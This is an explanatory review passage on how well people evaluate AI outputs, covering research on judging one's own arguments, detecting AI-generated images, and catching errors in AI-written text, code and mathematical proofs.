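People may also judge better than they produce because they check other people's work more carefully than their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by having people judge arguments they had written a few minutes earlier, presented as someone else's.

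In the first experiment, 237 people recruited online solved five short logic problems. For each problem, they chose one of five answers and wrote an argument for it. They then saw each problem again with a reminder of their own answer, plus an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their minds.

On one problem, the experimenters presented the participant's real answer and argument as the other person's, and presented a different answer as the participant's own. This substitute was the right answer if the participant had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer if the participant had been right.

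Afterwards, 53% said that they had noticed the switch, and Trouche and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. Of the others, 56% rejected their own argument. In a second experiment with 174 people, 46% noticed, and 58% of the others rejected their own argument. The rejections were partly deserved:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Own invalid arguments that people rejected | 66% | 69% |
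| Own valid arguments that people rejected | 41% | 43% |

If rejecting an argument counts as flagging it as wrong, the whole group's rates imply a $d'$ of about 0.63 in the first experiment and 0.68 in the second. People could therefore tell their sound arguments from their unsound ones, but not well. They rejected about four in ten of their own sound arguments when they thought somebody else had written them.

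The second experiment also shows how little people checked their arguments while writing them. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer. Among those who later missed the switch, 24% changed a valid answer and 20% changed an invalid one, so writing the argument didn't help them separate right answers from wrong ones.

After people judged the disguised argument, the share of right answers rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second. These 21-point rises overstate the gain, because people first had five answers to choose from but at the end had two in front of them, one right and one wrong. The analysis excludes the few who chose anything else. Guessing at random between the two would have given 50%, so the final scores are 12 and 14 points above chance.

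Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* also suggests that participants who missed the switch may not have been paying much attention, because those who noticed it tended to have done well on the problems. Inattention could explain why so many participants defended an answer they had never given. It explains less well why they rejected invalid arguments more often than valid ones, since people who paid no attention would have rejected both about equally often. The effect is probably real among less careful reasoners, but we can't tell from the experiments whether careful ones treat their own arguments the same way.

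The switch also changed two things at once. Participants thought that the argument came from someone else, and they thought that they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues put more weight on the disagreement, since earlier research had found that people check an argument more carefully when they reject its conclusion. If they are right, an answer from an AI system doesn't get careful scrutiny merely because someone else produced it. A reader who already agrees with it may be as lenient as if they had written it. (Group discussion may help for the same reason, because it brings people arguments for conclusions that they don't share.)

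People could have done this checking while they wrote, but mostly didn't. So the judging advantage here, unlike in sudoku or the guest list, doesn't come from checking being less work.

### When judging needs the same skill as producing

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that the skill needed to judge an answer is often the skill needed to produce it. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it in their own sentences and won't notice when others do. If this holds widely, the people who most need to check an AI system's work are the least able to do so.

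Kruger and Dunning gave students tests of humour, logic and grammar and asked them to estimate how they ranked among their peers. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Students in the top quarter tended to rank themselves too low. Kruger and Dunning concluded that poor performers lack the ability to see how badly they perform. In a further experiment, training in logic helped weak students recognise how badly they had done.

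Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in 2002 that much of this pattern could arise even if poor performers had no less insight into their ability than anyone else. People tend to rate themselves above average, and their estimates are only loosely related to their scores. In the extreme case, if everyone placed themselves at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, who average about the 12.5th percentile, would overestimate themselves by more than 50 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 87.5th, would underestimate themselves by more than 20. This looks much like Kruger and Dunning's result, even though the best students in the example know no more about their own standing than the worst.

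This criticism considerably weakens the famous result, which was about how people rank themselves, but another part of the study is closer to judging outputs. Some weeks after the grammar test, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter each graded five other students' tests. Their grades correlated with the true scores at an average of 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A bias in rating oneself can't produce this difference, because the students were grading other people.

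The grading experiment was small and left out the middle half of the class, and students who made little effort on the test may have made little effort at grading. The test also measured judging more than writing, because students had to decide whether an underlined phrase was correct or which rewording would fix it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people who misjudge grammar on a test also misjudge it in other people's tests, but much weaker evidence that people who can't write well can't recognise good writing. Even the grades that weak students gave had some relation to the true scores.

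The bicycle experiments arguably support Kruger and Dunning's view better than their own percentiles do. A person who doesn't know where the chain goes is likely both to draw it wrongly and to choose the wrong picture, and error rates on the two tasks were close. But the view can't hold for every task, because the host with the six written conditions could reject a bad guest list without knowing how to find a good one.

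## Recognising implausible images

To notice an error in a picture, a viewer has to compare what they see with something they know, such as how many fingers a hand has or how a word on a sign is spelled. People know some of these things much better than others. Some errors are visible only to a viewer who compares distant parts of the picture, which few people do.

### Five kinds of error

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) sorted the flaws in AI pictures of people into five kinds in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. They started with a list of flaws that researchers, news articles and online forums had described. Then they made more than 3,000 pictures with the image generators Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. They showed 450 of these, mixed with 149 real photographs, to 50,444 people, and then revised the list.

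*Anatomical implausibilities* are unrealistic body features, such as extra fingers, misaligned eyes or strange teeth. Viewers can judge these against the bodies they see every day, but this does not always work. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, flipped the eyes and mouth upside down in 140 photographs of faces and had people rate how natural each picture looked. The change made upright faces look much less natural, but had far less effect when the whole face was upside down. People seem to compare the whole face with the upright faces they are used to, and probably don't inspect each feature separately, so the comparison fails when the face is upside down.

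*Functional implausibilities* are flaws that would stop an object from working as intended. Kamali and colleagues found that people missed AI images with functional flaws more often than those with anatomical or stylistic flaws. The bicycle experiments suggest why, since many participants didn't know where the chain goes and didn't work it out.

Writing in a picture may also be garbled. Anyone who can read the language will probably notice a misspelled shop sign immediately, but a viewer who doesn't read Chinese can't tell real characters from invented ones.

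*Sociocultural implausibilities* are scenes that don't fit the norms of a culture or society. The picture of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket, which spread widely in March 2023, looks odd to anyone who knows how popes dress. But a pope could wear one, so the picture's oddness is weaker evidence that it is fake than a physical impossibility would be, such as a shadow falling towards the only lamp in a room. A viewer who treats unusual scenes as false will also reject real photographs of unusual events.

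*Stylistic artifacts*, such as shiny or plastic-looking skin, are mainly clues to whether an image is AI-generated, and often aren't errors. Heavy retouching can give a real photograph the same look.

The fifth kind, *violations of physics*, includes floating objects, which are easy to see, and wrong shadows, which usually aren't.

### Where people look

In the survey from *AI-Generated Images*, 100 people gave twelve kinds of reasons for the spots they marked. Five concerned image quality, such as lighting, texture or a blurred background. The other seven concerned content, such as wrong anatomy, unreadable writing, objects with an impossible design, or a well-known person behaving out of character. One group of people complained that the picture had no imperfections.

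When a picture showed a person, participants marked the person about 70% of the time, mostly on the face or hands. They marked the background less often than in pictures without people. They paid even more attention to the face when the person was a celebrity. This suggests that an error in the background behind a celebrity, such as an impossible staircase, has a good chance of going unnoticed.

However, the survey can't show how often people notice such flaws. All 52 pictures were AI-generated and participants were asked to find traces of AI, so they were looking for flaws they might have missed in a newspaper. Because the set included no real photographs, the survey also can't show how often they would have marked a normal hand as flawed.

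### Shadows, reflections and perspective

Anyone with a ruler can check whether the shadows, reflections and perspective in a picture are consistent. In a scene with one small light, a straight line from a point on a shadow through the point that casts it leads to the light. Several such lines drawn on the picture should therefore all meet at one point, which may lie outside the frame, or run parallel. The same is true of lines that join points on objects to their reflections in a flat mirror, and of edges that are parallel in the scene, such as the two sides of a straight road.

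People are bad at spotting implausible images by eye. In 2010, Hany Farid and Mary Bravo tested whether people notice errors in shadows, reflections and the perspective of flat surfaces. *Humans Are Easily Fooled by Digital Images* (2015) reports that they did poorly on all three. Sophie Nightingale, Farid and colleagues followed with seven experiments on shadows and reflections in 2019. People did better when the error was larger, but still did poorly overall.

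Earlier studies had found that one wrongly lit object stands out in a regular array of similar objects. In 2005, Yuri Ostrovsky, Patrick Cavanagh and Pawan Sinha removed the regularity, and people then had great difficulty finding the odd object. The researchers concluded that the visual system estimates the direction of the light in each part of a scene but doesn't check that these estimates agree.

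Image generators have tended to make this kind of mistake. In *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022), Farid found that shadows and structures in generated scenes were mostly consistent within a small area but not across the whole picture. Reflections were often implausible, he thought because they are rarer in training images. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023) describes street scenes from Firefly in which pedestrians' shadows don't fit the lighting, and rooms from DALL-E 3 in which ceiling lines and window frames don't fit the perspective. Later generators may make fewer of these mistakes, as Farid expected. He suggested that developers could deliberately add slight perspective errors that people would hardly notice but software could use to identify AI images.

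*Qualitative Failures of Image Generation Models and Their Application in Detecting Deepfakes* (2023), an earlier catalogue of flaws, similarly describes perspective errors. The brain often corrects them automatically, so a viewer has to examine each angle of an object deliberately.

People notice some geometric errors. In a study of inserted objects, *A Deep Perceptual Measure for Lens and Camera Calibration* (2022), viewers almost always noticed when an object was tilted by 12° or more relative to the background, but missed tilts of up to about 2.5°. They were much more tolerant of objects whose perspective was too weak for the scene than of objects whose perspective was too strong.

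Fukiage also tested how people judge physically wrong shadows and reflections, using computer-made scenes with several objects on a floor. Mirroring the floor but not the objects made the shadows or reflections wrong. How unnatural a wrong shadow looked depended on the object's shape. People were sensitive to even small errors in a reflection's colour. This fits the idea that viewers are better at local comparisons, because they can compare an object with the reflection next to it but have to check a shadow's direction against the rest of the scene.

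The ratings are useful because the experimenter knew what was wrong with each picture and the same people also rated the correct version. But a low naturalness rating doesn't mean the viewer could say what was wrong.

### Impossible motion

Movement in generated videos can also break physical laws, for example when a ball speeds up for no reason. Benchmarks such as VideoPhy test whether video models produce videos that follow physical laws, but they don't measure how many impossible movements viewers miss.

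There is more evidence on whether people can identify AI video. According to Kamali and colleagues, people do much better than guessing on deepfakes (videos in which software has altered a person's face or voice), perhaps because they are skilled at reading moving faces. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) examines r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members discuss whether pictures and videos are real. The group identified 18 of 21 AI videos and wrongly flagged 8 of 23 real ones. It also identified 58 of 74 AI images and wrongly flagged 34 of 105 real ones. The success rates for videos and images are close, and with only 44 videos the difference could be luck. The figures also don't show how often the group identified an AI video by its impossible motion.

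### Detection rates from near chance to 85%

Studies differ widely on how well people recognise still images made by AI. The table gives the shares of AI images and of real images that people labelled correctly, and the sensitivity ($d'$) that these rates imply.

| Study | Images | AI images | Real images | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | Hand-picked pictures of men and women | 52% | 56% | 0.19 |
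| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | News-type scenes | 46% | 84% | 0.91 |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Everyday scenes | 65% | 82% | 1.28 |
| *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* | Portraits | 85% | 86% | 2.09 |

The two middle rows cover only original files in the first round of testing. The lower averages given earlier for that study also include degraded copies and a second round.

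*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of images, text and voices from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people, on average, don't reliably do better than chance. But only 7 of the 34 estimates concern images, and 3 of those were significantly above 50%.

Ramos's method also makes it hard for a small study's results to count as better than chance. It calculates the margin of error from the number of participants, as if each had judged only one item. By that standard, Pavão's 165 participants would have needed to score nearly 58%. But they judged 20 images per session, and the standard error of their 54% average was about one percentage point, so they probably did slightly better than chance. Many of the other results that Ramos counts as no better than chance may also come from studies with too few participants to tell.

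The choice of images explains much of the remaining difference. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, reasoning that people who post AI pictures do the same. Even among these images, the share of correct answers ranged from 26% for the most deceptive to 87% for the easiest. A researcher could therefore get a very different average by choosing different images from the same pool. Kamali and colleagues also found that human selection of the images significantly affected how well people did.

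*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) made the task easier in several ways. The study took all its real photographs from one collection and used ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 to recreate them. Its 1,664 participants saw the answers to four practice images, then judged 20 portraits. The follow-up paper with the leading models suggests that this narrow, clean task partly explains the high score. It adds that people may be learning what AI images look like, though its data can't test this.

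How well people recognise AI images also depends on the generator. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 laypeople the kind of photographs that turn up in consumer disputes, such as spoiled food, dented cars and torn clothes. Overall accuracy was 65%, but people identified only 48.5% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51.0% of those from Flux-2-Max. Another study, which Ramos's review includes, found that people identified 64% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev.

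Accuracy also depends on the viewer. In the portrait study, it fell from about 88% for people in their twenties to about 66% for people in their sixties. The decline was steeper on phones (0.6 percentage points per year of age) than on computers (0.2 points), perhaps because small screens hide fine detail. But participants chose their own device, so phone and computer users may have differed in other ways.

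Looking longer probably helps people recognise implausible images. Pavão's participants took about seven seconds per image, and their slower answers were more often right than their fast ones, which were close to random. This alone doesn't prove that the extra time helped, because careful people may both take longer and do better. But Kamali and colleagues varied the display time at random and found that it significantly affected accuracy.

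Pictures lose detail as people share them. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, participants identified 65% of AI images of everyday scenes in their original form, 47% after the files had passed through several social media and messaging apps, and 42% after someone had scanned or photographed a print or a screen. Texture, edges and clarity made up 26% of the reasons participants gave for their judgements of original images and 52% for shared images, so they may have been reacting to damage from compression.

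In the follow-up study, the best of 19 AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8% on the same pictures, against 88.5% for adults in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits but also called 23% of the real ones AI, so it scored only 88.6%. Both models were better than the young adults at telling AI portraits from real ones ($d'$ of 3.1 and 3.4, against about 2.4), but people were less biased towards either answer.

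The models' lead over people on portraits may not extend to other pictures. The four models that Tan and colleagues tested never mistook an authentic photograph for an AI image, but they caught only 6% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, while people caught almost half. These four models were older than the ones that did best on portraits, so the difference may be due to the models as well as the pictures.

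### Removing a clue without changing the edit

*Inpainting* is using AI to fill in part of a real photograph, for example to replace a parked car with a tree. Common inpainting tools convert the whole picture into a compressed form and back, which slightly alters even the parts the user didn't ask to change. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, made a second version of each edited picture by restoring the original pixels outside the edited area and leaving the AI-made part unchanged.

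They then asked 153 people to judge 20 pictures each, with no time limit, as real or AI-edited. People wrongly flagged 28.4% of the real photographs. They correctly flagged 63.8% of the ordinary edits, but only 56.2% of the edits with a restored background. The sensitivities are

$$d'_{\text{ordinary}} = z(0.638) - z(0.284) \approx 0.35 - (-0.57) = 0.92,$$

$$d'_{\text{restored}} = z(0.562) - z(0.284) \approx 0.16 - (-0.57) = 0.73.$$

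People flagged the restored pictures almost twice as often as real photographs, so Nebioglu and colleagues are too pessimistic in describing them as close to guessing. They base that description on 56.2% being only about six points above 50%. Tan and colleagues similarly call the 48.5% and 51.0% from the dispute photographs indistinguishable from chance, but those rates amount to guessing only if people also flagged about half of the authentic photographs.

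The fall from 0.92 to 0.73 came mainly from faces. In portraits whose edited area didn't touch the face, restoring the background reduced the share that people caught from 70.6% to 55.1%. In indoor scenes without faces, the share fell only from 57.9% to 57.3%. People seem to have noticed slight damage to faces that the tool was supposed to leave alone, and to have often missed the edit itself.

### Fewer errors to see

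The participants' eyesight and knowledge were the same for both versions, but they caught fewer of the restored pictures because those contained less evidence. Better image generators can have the same effect on a larger scale, so a drop in origin detection over the years doesn't show that people have become worse at seeing errors.

Suppose viewers flag as AI-generated 90% of AI images with a visible error and 30% of all images without one, real or AI. If 80 of 100 AI images contain a visible error, viewers flag 78 of the 100 ($0.9 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 20$). If a better generator leaves visible errors in only 20, the same viewers flag 42. Their $d'$ for telling AI images from real ones falls from 1.3 to 0.3, even though they notice errors as well as before.

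Kamali and colleagues measure how photorealistic an AI-generated image is by how often people fail to recognise it as AI-generated. Low accuracy in their study therefore reflects the image's realism as much as the viewer's ability. An earlier guide from Northwestern University, *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), likewise warns that AI images don't always contain visible flaws.

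High scores can also mislead. When Kim and Kim asked phone users how they had decided, those who mentioned texture scored 4 points higher than similar people who didn't, and those who mentioned a painting-like look scored 2.4 points higher. Neither clue means that anything in the portrait is impossible. People who relied on intuition also scored slightly higher. People can't always report accurately how they decided, but these answers suggest that many participants recognised a style more than they found errors.

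People may also notice an error without concluding that the image is fake. Kamali and colleagues mention a deepfake study in which participants noticed flaws but rarely attributed them to manipulation. An origin test would count these participants as having missed the fake, even though they saw that something was wrong.

The better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers knew what was wrong with each picture. People did well on upright faces and on the captions in West and colleagues' image tests, but poorly on shadows, reflections and perspective. None of these experiments repeated the same test over several years, so they can't show whether people's ability to notice errors has changed.

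### Training, feedback and discussion

Seeing a few labelled examples can help considerably. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, participants were tested on telling AI images from real ones, looked at a few extra images with their labels, and were tested again. They then identified 56% of AI images, up from 42%, and 82% of real images, up from 78%. Their $d'$ rose from about 0.56 to 1.06, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

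For everyday scenes, nearly all of the improvement on AI images came from degraded copies. Participants went from 47% to 66% on shared images and from 42% to 63% on scanned or photographed ones, but only from 65% to 66% on originals. They may have learned mainly to tell compression damage from signs of AI. On news-type scenes, they also improved on the originals, from 46% to 59%. However, nobody took the test twice without seeing the examples, so ordinary practice could explain part of the gain. (Practice did little in Pavão's experiment, where people who played again improved only slightly.)

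Other studies also support training. Elmas describes an experiment on artificial faces in which some people learned about specific flaws, some saw how a generator makes faces, and some did both. All three groups did better than people without training. The intelligence analysts described earlier also improved without becoming much more suspicious. Kim and Kim, summarising earlier research, say that giving people a list of clues may do little, while training with feedback can work under some conditions. A list also goes out of date. Tan and colleagues warn that distorted text, once a reliable clue, is becoming less reliable.

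People's accounts of their own suspicion aren't a good guide to whether training has made them too suspicious. In *Bridging the Gap*, 70% of the everyday group and 89% of the news group said they choose "AI" when they can't decide, but both groups leaned towards "real" in the test.

On r/RealOrAI, the suspicion does show up in the answers. Some members post pictures whose origin they know and challenge the others to identify it. After 12 hours, a program summarises the group's view before revealing the answer. Across 285 such posts, Elmas found that the group was right 72% of the time. It caught 95 of 119 AI posts but also flagged 55 of 166 real ones as AI, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.27 and a bias towards answering "AI" ($c \approx -0.20$). The odds that the group would wrongly flag a real post rose by about 16% a month. The group also seemed to get better at catching AI posts, so its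 overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

These results aren't directly comparable with those of laboratory studies, because members choose what to post and may prefer pictures that are likely to fool people. About 70% of the individual comments that gave reasons relied on how the picture looked or sounded, and only 4% on tracing it to its source. Tracing was about four times as common in the summaries of the group's reasoning. Finding the original photograph can establish where a picture came from even when the picture contains no visible errors.

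## Finding errors in text, code and proofs beyond the reader's skill

A wrong date looks just like a right one, and a faulty line of code or a false step in a proof doesn't stand out the way a sixth finger does in an image. To find such an error, a reader has to look up the fact, trace what the program would do, or work through the proof's reasoning from one line to the next. These checks take time and often require some of the knowledge needed to write the answer. Readers who skip them tend to judge an answer by how it looks, and AI-written answers usually look good.

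### Looking up a fact

When good sources exist, people can judge an answer much better by looking things up. Someone who couldn't explain the rules on refunds for delayed buses can still find them and compare them with a chatbot's answer. But this only works if the reader opens the source and notices whether it supports the claim.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots about a summit on AI and democracy in Brussels in April 2025 that never took place. Google's Gemini described the event and its outcomes and cited credible sources, but the sources only discussed topics such a summit might have covered. A reader who checked only that the sources exist would have found nothing wrong.

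Omissions are even harder to catch by looking up individual statements, because an answer that leaves out an important exception may contain no false statements.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, Nature, 2024) measured how often people accept wrong answers from language models. People labelled answers as correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure. The tasks ranged from easy to hard and included addition, anagrams, geography and science questions. According to Nature's news report, people accepted roughly 10% to 40% of the wrong answers, on easy questions as well as hard ones. Zhou and colleagues found very few difficulty levels at which people reliably caught the errors, so using the models only for easy questions wouldn't have solved the problem.

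The study also found that newer models often gave a plausible wrong answer where older ones had avoided the question. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates are historical. The rates also don't measure sensitivity, because that would require knowing how often people rejected correct answers.

### Judging by length and references

In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, three evaluators scored answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote which answer. Two analysts scored the answers themselves and then reviewed the evaluators' scores and comments. All five were academic researchers in communication technology, so they probably had more practice at critical reading than most users.

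The evaluators tended to give better marks to long, well-structured answers with many references, even when the references were outdated or irrelevant. They complained that one clear and complete answer was too brief. Gemini wrote 1,551 words on the rights of delayed bus passengers, while Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, wrote 386. The analysts found that the extra length didn't improve Gemini's answer proportionately, but the evaluators didn't always object to it.

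The evaluators overlooked some errors that they could have found without outside knowledge, by reading the prompt and the answer carefully. One prompt asked for a plan for a cherry blossom trip to Japan, but said the traveller could only go in mid-May. Le Chat suggested three blossom festivals that fall outside those dates, and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by then. The evaluators rarely reported misplaced information like this.

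Evaluators also disagreed about what deserved a low score. One gave a travel plan the lowest mark for relevance because it had no actual train schedule. Another made nearly the same complaint but gave it a middling mark, and the third gave it the top mark without comment. Evaluators also sometimes scored how detailed an answer was when they were supposed to score whether it was correct.

Three evaluators are too few to estimate how common these habits are, and the study didn't count how many errors they caught or how many correct statements they flagged. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), cited by Oliveira and colleagues, found that people trust longer answers more even when those answers are less accurate.

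Length isn't a foolish thing to go by when the writer is a person. Someone who can write four detailed paragraphs on bus refunds has probably read the rules. A language model can write them whether or not it has reliable information about the rules, so the length is much weaker evidence. (If raters reward long answers, training on their ratings may also make models write more of them.)

### Evaluators who know the subject

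Evaluators who know a subject can judge an answer by more than its appearance. Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues studied this with ontologies in *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)* (2023). Ontologies are structured vocabularies that define a field's terms and record how they relate. The Cell Ontology, for example, defines "mitral cell" and lists it as a kind of interneuron.

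In one study, three language models wrote definitions for ontology terms, most of them recently added. Ontology editors and curators then scored these definitions alongside the ones human curators had written, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant acceptable, the human definitions averaged 4.07 for overall quality, compared with 3.63 for those from GPT-3.5-turbo and 3.57 for those from GPT-4.

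Evaluators could also rate their confidence in each judgment. The gap between their scores for human definitions and for the best model's definitions grew with their confidence (correlation 0.973). Evaluators with the lowest confidence scored the two about equally.

This number probably overstates the strength of the relationship for individual people. It is based on average scores at only five confidence levels, and averaging hides most of the variation between evaluators and between terms. Toro and colleagues also measured confidence rather than expertise, and confidence may also depend on how obscure the term is.

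The shrinking gap suggests that less confident evaluators were worse at telling better definitions from worse ones, but it doesn't show which mistake they made. Toro and colleagues think these evaluators accepted flawed AI definitions as correct. The evaluators could also have missed what was better about the human definitions and rated them lower.

Low confidence was a useful warning here, although Kruger and Dunning's account suggests that the weakest judges wouldn't know they were weak. A team using these definitions could have sent the ones that evaluators felt unsure about to someone else. This may work less well for ordinary users, since the evaluators all edited or curated ontologies and probably had some idea of what they didn't know.

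### Tracing a program

A reviewer can check a program by running it, which isn't possible with an essay. But this only shows what the program does with the inputs the reviewer thought to try.

Suppose a program has to find a name in a sorted list. It looks at the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the name, and repeats this with the other half. If *low* and *high* are the first and last positions that could still hold the name, the middle position is

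$$\text{middle} = \frac{\text{low} + \text{high}}{2}.$$

The formula is right, and a reviewer who traces the program with a list of ten or a thousand names will find nothing wrong. But many programs store whole numbers in a format whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. In a very long list, *low* could be 1.5 billion and *high* 2 billion. Their sum would exceed that limit and come out negative, and the program would try to read an entry that doesn't exist.

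Joshua Bloch, who wrote this search for Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that the fault had been there for about nine years. A well-known textbook had the same fault in a program that its author had proved correct. Finding it takes little skill in arithmetic, but the reviewer has to remember how the computer stores numbers while reading a line that looks like ordinary algebra.

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that AI assistance removes a safeguard against faults in unfamiliar code. Programmers who change such code by hand have to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. A reviewer can approve an AI system's change without understanding it, because the change has already passed the automated tests.

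The reviewer may not notice this lack of understanding either. Spinellis cites experiments in which students greatly overestimated how well they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers, as people also do with bicycles.

He also thinks that people's mistakes are easier to catch than a model's. A programmer may slip, forget something or misread the specification, and a reviewer who thinks about the problem differently will often notice the mistake. A language model writes what is probable, so its faulty code tends to resemble good code. People also tend to trust automated systems too much. They accept wrong suggestions, such as a routine that duplicates an existing one, and overlook omissions, such as missing error handling.

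These arguments are reasonable, but Spinellis gives no detection rates, and the faulty search shows that people also write errors that look like good code. Automated tests make a reviewer's job harder whoever wrote the program, because they remove the faults that are easy to expose and the reviewer mostly sees the ones they missed.

In 2013 Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application for security flaws. It had seven known vulnerabilities, and none of the developers found them all. More experienced developers weren't necessarily better at finding them, which is some evidence against Spinellis's view that junior programmers are at greater risk.

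Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of them were probably just more willing to report possible flaws. Finding security flaws is only one part of code review, and this experiment took place before AI systems wrote much code.

### Refereeing AI proofs

A proof should be easier to judge than most texts because each line should follow from earlier lines or a cited result. Software such as Lean can check the steps, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

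The best evidence on how experts judge AI proofs comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems whose solutions they have not yet published. *First Proof* (2026) introduced the first ten problems in February, without a formal grading scheme. According to The Sociable, when the organisers tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think on these problems, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but experts judged only two correct.

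AI companies and the public could then try the problems for a week. Moskowitz's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the organisers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet. For some problems, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the company presented the best of a few attempts, as chosen by human judgment. This kind of selection makes errors harder to find.

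*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves and obtained 39 proofs of up to 12 pages each. They recruited 30 expert referees and gave each proof to two or three of them under a code name. After reading the referees' reports, the editors rated 5 proofs as essentially flawless, 12 as needing minor revisions and 3 as needing major revisions, and rejected the other 19.

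Some of the rejected proofs were marked as incomplete, but others were presented as finished. The referees often found that the AI proofs covered routine steps in meticulous detail but justified the hardest step with a vague appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that didn't contain the result.

A reader who checks only a sample of a proof's steps can easily miss an error. If one of 40 steps is false, a reader who checks ten at random has only a 25% chance of checking the false one. A reader who chooses the steps they can follow will probably do worse, since those are the routine ones, where an error is less likely. An expert knows which step ought to be hard and can check that step first.

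The referees exposed errors in several ways:

| Field of the problem | Error in the AI proof | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | It quoted a theorem, nearly identical to the problem itself, from an earlier paper | The paper contains no such theorem |
| Metric geometry (another system) | Two false inequalities on the first page | The two sides grow at different rates when the shapes get bigger |
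| Discrete probability | A false claim that the rest of the proof relied on | The referees constructed a counterexample |
| Stochastic equations | It cited a result as holding everywhere | The result holds only "almost everywhere" |
| Von Neumann algebras | A made-up definition of the central concept | An expert knew the real definition |

The false inequalities were easy to find because enlarging the shapes by a factor $c$ multiplied one side by $c^4$ and the other by $c^5$. One side must overtake the other as the shapes grow or shrink, so the inequality can't hold at every size. A referee who notices this can tell that the inequality is false without finding the step that went wrong.

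The error about stochastic equations was much harder to spot. "Almost everywhere" is a technical term that allows exceptions, as long as their total size is zero. Almost every number between 0 and 1 is irrational in this sense, but one half isn't. For the proof to work, the result had to hold without exceptions, and the AI system had called this the key point. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

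Checking the proofs was slow even for experts. Thirty referees met for two days, which is about one and a half days of expert time per proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the four systems, produced its ten proofs for $117 in total. Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was how hard the solutions are to check.

The referees still judged some AI proofs far faster than mathematicians had found their own. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy estimate that they spent four to five months on work that led to the problem they contributed. After at most a few days of grading, all three referees agreed that two of the AI proofs were correct. This is good evidence that judging a proof can take less time than producing one, but the comparison favours the referees because they could check the AI proofs against Greene and McCoy's solution and already knew that the statement was true.

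Some correct proofs were hard to recognise as correct. One of the referees for Greene and McCoy's problem found a flawless proof quite difficult to check line by line. Moskowitz reports that other correct solutions were so strange or clunky that mathematicians needed hours to decipher them. A hurried reader could easily have rejected these proofs. To prevent this, the organisers told referees not to rate a comprehensible, correct proof below "minor revisions", however badly written.

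Experts didn't always agree on the grade. Referees debated whether to reject one proof about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence) or ask for major revisions. The proof relied on a result that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the result was probably true, but after spending a lot of time on it, they concluded that proving it would take substantial work.

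*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' reports to build a test for automatic checkers. The test excluded one error-prone system and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of about 30. Some of the disagreements may have been over neighbouring grades rather than whether a step was false. To choose between minor and major revisions, referees had to decide whether they could trust a competent mathematician to fix the error or would need to see the correction themselves. Scientific American calls the threshold for a basically correct proof "somewhat murky" and counts six or seven of the ten problems as solved, while Abouzaid and colleagues count seven.

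For the third batch, whose results came out in October 2026, referees scored each proof from −1 to 1. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that declining a problem scored zero, so a bad proof could score lower than no proof. Siege declined five of the ten problems and gave passing proofs for three. ProofCouncil, the best system, gave passing proofs for nine, and GPT-6 Astra for seven.

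A pass required an average score of at least 0.5, which allowed small, easily corrected errors. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the evaluation includes the burden of reading wrong proofs by design. It also warns against combining the second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

### Whether the work answers the question

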